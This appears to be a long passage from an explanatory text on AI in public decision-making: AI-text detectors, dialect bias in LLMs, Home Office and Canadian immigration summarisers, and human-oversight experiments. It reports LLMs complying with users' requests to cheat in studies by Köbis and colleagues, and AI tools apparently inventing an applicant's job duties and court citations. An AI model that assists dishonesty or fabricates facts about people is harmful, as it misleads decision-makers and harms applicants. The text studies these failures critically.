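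The same rule can work against the accused. In a case before the Upper Tribunal, the Home Office argued that a man who lost in 2017 could not dispute the finding again.

In a second ruling in 2026, Williams made the Home Office remove passages that still implied cheating in different wording, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences*. The department has settled several linked claims, and the rest continue. In Bovens's terms, it has had to explain itself to auditors, MPs and judges, and has faced some consequences. Twelve years after the first visas were cancelled, none of these proceedings has penalised a named official.

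### Detectors of AI-written text

Plagiarism software can show a lecturer the page a student copied, but a detector of AI-written text has no source to point to, so it outputs a score. Many detectors base this score on how predictable the words are, because LLMs favour probable ones. A careful student with a limited English vocabulary also writes predictably, so a detector can wrongly flag their work as AI-written.

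In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

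Those detectors are long out of date. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector wrongly flagged almost no human writing as AI-generated, while an older open-source one flagged a great deal. A university therefore needs to know the error rates of the detector it uses on writing like its students'.

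As with Germany's dialect software, many of the people a detector flags may be innocent, even if its error rate is low. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 500. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest essays would flag 640 essays, 190 of them honest.

| | Essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 500 | 450 |
| Honest | 9,500 | 190 |
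| Total | 10,000 | 640 |

Of the 640 accused students, 190 are innocent, or about 30%.

The result depends on how common cheating is. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites figures from the software company Turnitin showing that 10% of recent Australian submissions were more than 80% AI-written. If 1,000 of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, the share of the accused who are innocent would fall to about 17%. But Turnitin's figures come from its own detection software, so they may include some false alarms.

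The result also varies between groups, which the university's overall figure would not show. Among 1,000 students writing in a second language, suppose 50 submit machine-written essays and the detector catches 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the honest students, it accuses 95 of them, so about two thirds of the accused are innocent.

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Bergin (2025), reporting for ABC News, describes Madeleine, a nursing student who was accused during her final placement, while she was applying for jobs. The investigation took six months, during which her transcript read "results withheld", according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025).

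Turnitin had warned that its detector might be inaccurate and should not be the only basis for action against a student. Yet an Australian university's case rested on a single detector report, and students had to prove their innocence, according to NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating*. Futurism reports that staff demanded handwritten and typed notes and entire internet search histories. One wrongly accused student said people comply because they would otherwise face the cost of repeating a unit. A search history can't prove much, since a student could have used a chatbot on another device.

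The university called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. This is close to the 30% in the example, but the two figures measure different things. The university may have dismissed cases against some students who had cheated, and some honest students may have failed to prove their innocence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

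A rule that staff must find other evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. The University of Melbourne says that a detector report alone can't support an allegation of misconduct, but students and tutors told the student magazine Farrago that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence. A lecturer who already suspects a student can easily take an unusually polished paragraph as confirmation.

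### Dialect prejudice in LLMs

Madeleine at least knew what the university accused her of, whereas a person may never find out that an LLM judged her less favourably because of her dialect.

In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English that didn't mention the speaker's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they sentenced these speakers to death in about 28% of cases, compared with 23% for speakers of Standard American English. Training on human feedback led models to avoid openly negative statements about Black people but didn't remove the prejudice against the dialect, so a company that tested its model only by asking about race would miss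 it.

Speakers of German dialects face a similar bias. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with versions in standard German. Every model they tested associated the dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions about them.

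Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in that dialect. Earlier work had found little bias when researchers named a demographic group, so whatever reduced bias against some groups apparently didn't extend to dialect speakers. If an office uses an LLM to summarise its cases, a well-meant note that the applicant "speaks Bavarian" could therefore do her more harm than a letter she wrote in dialect.

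These experiments used constructed decisions, so they don't show how often real people have been refused a job or a flat because of their dialect. They also tested models that developers have since replaced. An organisation can run a similar test on its current system by submitting the same letters in dialect and in standard German and comparing the scores. An applicant can't prove from a refusal letter that her dialect counted against her, because she doesn't know how her letter would have scored in standard German.

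## What happened when immigration offices used AI to summarise cases?

Britain's Home Office, which cancelled tens of thousands of visas over the TOEIC English test, now uses an LLM to summarise asylum seekers' statements. Canada's immigration department refused a scientist residence and acknowledged in the refusal letter that AI had generated some of the content. Both governments say an official makes every decision.

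### The Home Office's two tools

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools the department tested in 2024. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' typed questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in other countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), a report by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that wants the department to suspend the tools.

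| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers took about 49 minutes per transcript instead of the usual 72, a saving of 23 minutes, or 32%. The figures are rough because caseworkers logged their own times and the department chose offices that were available.

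The department also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that about the same proportion met its standards with and without each tool. It concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. But in the summary pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The finding for the summary tool therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check.

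Six of the 26 users who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. The designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple, so the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search the transcript to check it.

The pilot was probably too small to detect harm. If the specialists had let the flawed summaries through and one in ten had led to a wrong decision, that would have affected about three of the 334 cases (0.9%), and the department reviewed only a sample of the 334.

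### The check that ended with the pilot

All asylum caseworkers got the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. That month, a member of Parliament asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, a written answer dated 28 April, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, and that it was still setting out how to evaluate the summary tool. He mentioned no check of the summaries before caseworkers use them. When asked about error rates eight days earlier, he had given only the figures from the pilot.

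Specialists now check only a few summaries. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second stage they examined 56 summaries, and 30 failed. Open Rights Group estimates that the department handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, so the specialists saw about 0.3% of the summaries. The true share may be slightly higher because the tool only went live on 27 April, but the pilot's check on every summary has clearly ended.

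The 30 second-stage failures are 15% of the 203. If the specialists chose summaries at random, chance alone probably doesn't explain why both 15% and 22% are higher than the pilot's 9%. But the two tests used different standards. Illingworth (2026) examined the department's description of its marking form in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. A summary fails if it is no use as an introduction to a case or scores badly for factual consistency. The form also scores whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't fail a summary by itself. In the pilot, missing information was enough to have a summary removed, so the newer figures may not count some omissions that the pilot's specialists would have caught.

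Caseworkers can report problems to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If caseworkers had used just 10,000 summaries and 15% were flawed, they would have come across 1,500 bad ones. They may have missed the flaws, or corrected them without telling anyone.

The policy search tool is checked less. In April Norris said that specialists were still testing it, and that caseworkers had been trained to use it but had no standard operating procedure. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped by August. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full country note, which is a sensible safeguard, but the notes are summaries too. Open Rights Group's *AUTOMATING THE HOSTILE ENVIRONMENT* (2026) points out that the tool's answers are therefore summaries of summaries.

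### The sums for 1,000 cases

The summary tool would save caseworkers about 383 hours over 1,000 cases, at 23 minutes per case. About 90 of the summaries would be flawed if the pilot's error rate held, and between 150 and 220 at the rates in the later sample.

Keeping the pilot's check could easily take more time than the tool saves. The 23 minutes saved are caseworkers' time, and the Home Office gives no figure for how long the specialists took. Making sure that a summary leaves out nothing important means reading the transcript, which takes about 72 minutes without the tool, or 1,200 hours for 1,000 cases. If specialists checked one summary in 20, as the fictional Penbrook council did, they would need 60 hours and most of the saving would remain. But they would find only four or five of the 90 flawed summaries, and caseworkers would use the rest.

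A flawed summary may not lead to a wrong decision, since an error such as a wrong date may not matter and a caseworker who reads the transcript may spot a more serious one. But a mistaken refusal can send someone back to a country where they are in danger, so even a few mistaken refusals would be a serious harm to accept for the 383 hours saved.

It is also unclear whether the savings have made the system faster. Campbell, in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, reports that the government had told reporters the tool would save "44 years of time". Open Rights Group calculates that the department has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. The tool is unlikely to be the cause, since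 staffing or the mix of claims could easily have a larger effect than a difference of 23 minutes.

### A summary the applicant never sees

An applicant can correct the record of her interview but can't see the summary of it. She is the person most likely to notice that the summary has left out an arrest or repeated an earlier mistake by an interpreter or translation program.

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published an 84-page legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes its main conclusions. The barristers think asylum seekers have a common law right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case, to know how it is used, and to receive the summaries. Applicants apparently aren't told, which the barristers consider likely to be unlawful.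 They also see a significant risk that a caseworker who relies on the summary will overlook relevant evidence or base the decision on a material error of fact. Either could be a ground for challenging the decision.

A campaign group paid for this opinion, and no court seems to have ruled on either tool yet. The facts behind the opinion are less disputed. In August 2026 Turley confirmed that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. In a June briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that the Home Office had published no data protection or equality impact assessment for either tool. The department had reported completing the equality assessments by April 2025, and it has since released the data protection assessments with parts blacked out. It also refuses to disclose the instructions it gives the summariser. In Lee and colleagues'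 experiment on company filings, changing such instructions changed how often a summary altered the final rating.

Outsiders can't tell whether the errors mainly affect certain groups. The evaluation compared outcomes with and without summaries for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but the pilot was too small to test all the others. Language programs perform unevenly, so the error rate for some applicants could be much higher than the 9% average.

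A Home Office spokesperson responded to the legal opinion by saying "AI will not decide asylum claims", Newswav reported. The department also says its design follows the human-in-the-loop principle. This is true, but the barristers object that the person deciding may rely on a text that is wrong, which could happen even if AI never decided a claim.

As of October 2026, no independent inspector had examined the tools, and the Home Office planned no independent audit. Its reason, which Illingworth quotes, was that the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration". But caseworkers across the country already use them on real claims, so they are past the pilot stage, when this would be a good reason to delay an audit.

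### Kémy Adé's job duties

In February 2026 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked at McMaster University. In its refusal letter, IRCC wrote that her duties didn't match the Canadian work experience she was claiming, and described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done such work or mentioned it in her application, according to *When AI gets it wrong*, a column by a Canadian lawyer (Powell, 2026).

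The letter included a notice that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. According to the Toronto Star, which broke the story and is quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the notice also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The newspaper believed this was the first time the department had mentioned generative AI in a refusal. Without the notice, Adé would have had much less reason to suspect that AI was involved.

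Her lawyer said he couldn't understand how any human being could have made the decision, and that he would "love to see what the officer saw". The department replied that an officer had made it and that generative AI had played no part in the decision. That reply doesn't explain where the robot panels came from. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reports that the department had assessed her against a different occupation code from the one in her application. So an LLM may have invented the duties, as her lawyer believes, or someone may have attached the wrong code to her file and the generated text may have been based on that code. Either way, anyone who compared the duties with her application should have noticed the mistake within a minute.

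IRCC reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider. Neither a final decision nor a fuller explanation seems to have become public.

The department's accounts of its rules are also hard to reconcile. IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS*, a 2025 government briefing note, rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making" on applications. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that, after the Adé case, the department again said officers may not use such tools when deciding an application. Yet the notice in Adé's letter said that generative AI had helped to process her application. These statements are compatible only if processing an application is separate from deciding it.

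IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released the same month as the refusal, makes this separation. It lists "creating summaries" among low-risk administrative tasks that are not part of decision-making, and puts tools that assess applications in a medium-risk category. The low-risk label may be reasonable for the minutes of a meeting, but an officer deciding on Adé's application had to compare her duties with those of an occupation. If the AI supplied the description of her duties, the officer's comparison could be no more accurate than that description.

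In the same document, the department promises to check AI-generated information rigorously against reliable sources and accepts that it "is responsible for everything AI does". By its own standard, it is therefore responsible for the robot panels, whether a program or a person added them.

### Chinook and the Canadian courts

Canada's Federal Court had already considered a simpler tool called Chinook, which is based on Microsoft Excel. It displays information from the department's case system in a more convenient form and helps officers prepare their reasons. IRCC says it contains no AI and makes no recommendations. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the rulings on it.

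In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant argued that AI had been used, through Chinook, to help refuse a work permit. The judge found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that a decision's reasonableness doesn't depend on whether AI was used. In *Raja* (2023), another applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything.

A court can still set aside a decision that has an officer's name on it. In *Safarian* (2023) the court set aside a refusal whose reasons were mostly boilerplate and made no sense on the facts. In *Khosravi* (2023) the officer had barely considered the applicant's detailed study plan. The judge didn't find that Chinook had caused this, but recognised that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

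The court's approach would suit Adé because she would only have to prove that the department refused her because of duties that appear nowhere in her file, not that an LLM had invented anything. Powell notes that a court can set aside a refusal based on such facts.

In November 2026, a judge sent a case back to a Canadian tribunal, the Refugee Protection Division, without knowing the source of the tribunal's error. The tribunal had stripped a man of refugee status using a quotation from a Federal Court judgment that doesn't exist. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the judge called it a "phantom" decision and found it "completely unclear" where it had come from. Nobody raised AI in the proceedings, the tribunal's members are instructed not to use it for their decisions, and the man's own lawyer blames carelessness, although the error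 looks like a typical LLM hallucination.

In a British case from July, a judge found that the Home Office had refused a Moroccan woman asylum on the basis of an official note that had probably never existed, according to Betty de G. (2026), in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*. Open Rights Group has blamed an AI hallucination for a document behind an asylum refusal, apparently this one, but the case has not been traced to either of the department's tools.

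Omissions are much harder to challenge than inventions. Adé could read the false duties in her letter. If a summary had left out her research post and the officer had written that her experience was insufficient, she might have thought the officer had simply judged her career harshly. To blame the tool, she would have needed to know what it had left out, and the evidence might no longer exist. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court found that it could review the decision without the material Chinook had generated, but warned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice. An asylum seeker in Britain is in an even weaker position, because she doesn't know there was a summary.

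### What a signature proves

An official's signature shows who made the decision, so a tribunal or court knows whose reasons to examine. It also shows that a person had the chance to disagree, but not what that person read.

An official who has read only the summary can honestly defend how the decision follows from it, but can't vouch for the summary itself. Suppose Adé's officer saw only the generated duties. Somebody who wires control circuits doesn't have the experience of a medical researcher, so the refusal would have followed logically from those duties. A supervisor who checked the officer's reasoning against the same text would have approved it too. The error was in the generated duties, which neither of them could have checked without opening the application.

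IRCC's notice said that an officer had verified the generated content, which is a stronger claim than saying that an officer had signed off on it. Verifying a summary means comparing it with its source. If the officer did compare the text with Adé's real application, the failure is astonishing. The department shouldn't have called it verification if the officer only read the text and found it plausible.

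The Home Office relies on the rule that caseworkers read all the evidence, and doesn't claim that anyone verifies each summary. A caseworker who follows that rule can answer for the whole decision. But the department also advertises a saving of 23 minutes, and Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because some caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary served as a refresher, and people can read a long document faster when they know what it is about. The pilot measured how long caseworkers took but not how much of the transcript they read, so it can't show which explanation is right.

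The department could check whether caseworkers read the transcripts by comparing their written decisions with the transcripts and the 45 summaries that failed the first review. If a caseworker read the transcript carefully, her decision should deal correctly with anything important that the summary left out or distorted. If the same mistakes keep appearing in the decisions, the caseworkers were signing for evidence they hadn't read.

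## How do people behave when they delegate to a machine or check its work?

The Home Office can't easily tell how many flawed summaries its caseworkers notice, because in real casework nobody knows beforehand which ones are flawed. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. They can also offer people money for cheating and see whether a machine makes it easier to cheat, as it may have done for the fictional head of housing who rationed flats through a scoring program.

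### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch a die roll in private and report the result. They paid one US cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they could instruct in one of three ways.

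| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples to train it | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

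The range in the last row covers this experiment and a second one, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half did so whichever method they were offered. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the people who had no choice, so vagueness still changed what people asked the machine to do.

The researchers think a vague instruction spares people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" can hardly deny what she is doing, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Most people who turned the dial didn't turn it all the way, and some may not have thought they were cheating. Similarly, a head of housing who raises a cut-off from 60 to 70 has written down a rule that others can find. If he could instead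 tell a program to "prioritise value for money", he would never have to state whom he was turning away.

The whole project comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The later studies limit the claim that machines tempt people to cheat. When 390 people wrote instructions in plain language for both a human and an LLM, about a quarter asked for some cheating, but the researchers found no evidence that they asked the LLM for more than the human. The researchers then tried a tax game in which people earned money, declared it, and gave 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted the LLM to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but real difference.

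Humans and LLMs differed much more in how they responded. When participants asked for outright cheating in the die game, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans who refused gave up a bonus.

If people ask machines and colleagues for much the same things, the main danger of delegating to a machine is that no colleague has the chance to refuse. If a head of housing asked an official to find more reasons for refusals, the official might object, and would know about the request. But Köbis and colleagues point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a conversation does.

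The LLMs in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Reminding the tested LLMs that dishonesty is unfair reduced their compliance with requests to cheat. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each participant's instructions, worked best. To write such a ban, an organisation has to anticipate the specific form of cheating.

### Outrage and blame

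People may also escape some blame when a machine does the harm. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies about employers that discriminated by gender in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers' explanation is that people see less prejudice in an algorithm. Participants also gave companies less credit when an algorithm, rather than the staff, reduced inequality.

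An algorithm's lack of prejudiced motives is a poor reason to go easier on the company that chose it. The finding also helps explain why agency laundering can work on people who know that computers aren't to blame. The head of housing benefits if applicants are less angry with him, even if they don't blame the scoring program.

A professional who disagrees with a machine may get more blame. Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 US adults act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of the jurors found the radiologist liable when an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the system had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

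Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when they had information about the system's mistakes. Where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's all-clear was wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

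*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, tested whether people judged a radiologist differently depending on how she had worked. In each version, the AI correctly flagged a bleed, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient suffered brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% if she had also read it before the alert.

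The participants read short descriptions, whereas a real jury would hear experts and argue about the case. Still, a reviewer who expected such reactions would have a reason to defer to the machine that is unrelated to its accuracy. She would look worse if she wrongly overruled it than if she agreed with it and both were wrong.

### Reviewers given bad advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring advice. They recruited 528 people online in the US and gave them four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to construction manager.

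Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, people chose White and other candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates for a well-paid job, participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only the other candidates, participants favoured those about as strongly. When the simulated AI had a milder bias, modelled on how real LLMs ranked such CVs, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. The advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

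Because the four suitable candidates were equally qualified, following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. Anyone who picked three of the four had to favour one group. The experiment shows that a person in the loop may do nothing about a racial pattern visible on the screen. It doesn't show that people would have hired the unsuitable candidate on the simulated AI's advice, because the AI never recommended him.

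Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that companies use in bias training. Their choices seemed to go against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well at adding numbers or had repaid more of a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might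 lead them to discriminate.

These professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and say they found no automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

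But the generic AI still influenced them. Professionals working alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender preference disappeared, though a bias about nationality remained. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The professionals often overruled the generic AI, so a manager who counted how often they did so might have missed that their choices as a whole had shifted towards men.

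Training people to use LLMs doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

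The doctors given sound advice averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is an average over six cases, and both groups had good advice in three of them, so the gap in the other three may have been nearly twice as large. No group worked without an LLM, so it is unclear whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

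The council official could reasonably object that she has only seven minutes, and that anyone would catch more errors with more time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers about 20 minutes to research each question online. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question before researching it, and knew that such answers were usually but not always right.

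After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who stood to earn $15 for every correct answer. The researchers suspect that people gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. For example, a wrong answer about a contract can contain four true statements about contract law, and someone who looks those up will be reassured.

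The freelancers got 73–74% of the questions right, and GPT-4 had got 75%. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group of ten is too small to show that people do better without the AI, but the freelancers' many hours of checking added very little to its answers.

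### The error rate after review

Reviewers can miss a machine's errors and can also introduce new ones. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If a machine is wrong in 8% of cases, and reviewers correct half of its errors but make 3% of its correct outputs wrong, the final error rate is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 0.0676, or about 6.8%. A manager who knew only that the reviewers caught half the errors would expect 4%.

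Review reduces errors only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce, which means ed must be larger than (1 − e)f. With these reviewers, that happens only when the machine's error rate is above f/(d + f), or about 5.7%. If the provider improves the machine until it is wrong in 3% of cases, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, will raise the error rate to 4.4%.

Something similar happened in the other experiment by Recchia and colleagues. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, with two possible answers per question, and let them question an LLM that had originally got exactly three of the four right. The participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the LLM had been wrong, so d was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have answered incorrectly in about 18% of the cases where the LLM had been right.

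| Per 1,000 cases | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80 | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| Same reviewers, better machine | 30 | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| Recchia and colleagues | 250 | 94 | 134 | 290 |

The participants did much better than when they had guessed without help, but they would have done better still by accepting every original answer. The 94 corrections also slightly overstate how well they did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the LLM had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation.

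The formula gives every error equal weight, although some do far more harm. An office can prevent some of the more harmful errors by limiting what reviewers may change. If the council had officials review only refusals, their mistakes could never turn an acceptance into a refusal, though they could still give a flat to the wrong person and make it unavailable to someone else. The specialists in the Home Office's pilot could only remove a summary, so the only harm from a mistaken removal was some lost time for a caseworker.

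### When reviewers do better

A reviewer is most useful when she knows something the machine doesn't. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together outperformed either alone on tasks that people did better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, although this gap disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

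Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people working with an LLM beat both the LLM and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who questioned the LLM at length were less likely to be right than those who asked once or not at all. People may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the LLM's answer to everything else. This works only while people know things that the LLM doesn't. A Portuguese speaker could therefore review the council's translations very well, but the official who signs the refusals can't.

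Experts also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained people, including doctors. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

Reading arguments for both sides may help. In the experiment with 192 people, half read the LLM's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They weren't more accurate overall, but they were more accurate when the LLM's original answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. All the participants had written down their own guess before consulting the LLM, which is often recommended as a way to avoid deference, but many deferred anyway. In the study of freelancers, half were given a list of points to check, also written by GPT-4. It didn't help, perhaps because experts judged only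 about 40% of the points likely to be useful.

A 2026 trial found a clearer benefit from telling reviewers where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of them contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate the model usually was, and a green, amber or red light for each case showing how three other LLMs rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. But if the other LLMs share the mistake, the doctor sees a green light and has even less reason to doubt the advice.

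In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the European Commission's study, participants asked for guidance on when to overrule an AI and complained that they rarely found out whether a decision had been right. Guidance and feedback are both sensible requests, but the study didn't test whether providing them would reduce errors.

### From the laboratory to the office

Serious errors appeared in half of the doctors' cases and in a quarter of those given to participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. An official whose program is wrong in 5% of cases has much less reason to be suspicious. For that reason alone, reviewers in experiments may catch a larger share of errors than reviewers at work.

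Experience could change this in either direction. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe three possible patterns: people may trust the machine more and more, start ignoring it after too many alerts, or gradually learn when to rely on it. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. The third pattern seems to require that people discover the machine's mistakes, and at the council, complaints about mistranslations never go further than the phone line.

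People can also lose the skill that made them useful reviewers. Medical Economics mentions evidence of this among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. An office that measured its reviewers' performance in the first month would therefore need to measure it again a year later.

In the two hiring experiments, how often people followed biased advice depended heavily on the task. Participants in the US nearly always followed the most biased advice, while the European professionals followed theirs only slightly more than half the time. The Europeans had relevant experience, earned money for choosing well, and compared applicants who really differed. Nobody knows which of these explains the gap. The council can't take d and f from a published experiment, but it could estimate them by slipping files with known errors into the official's normal workload and having somebody else check a sample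 of the outputs she changed.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

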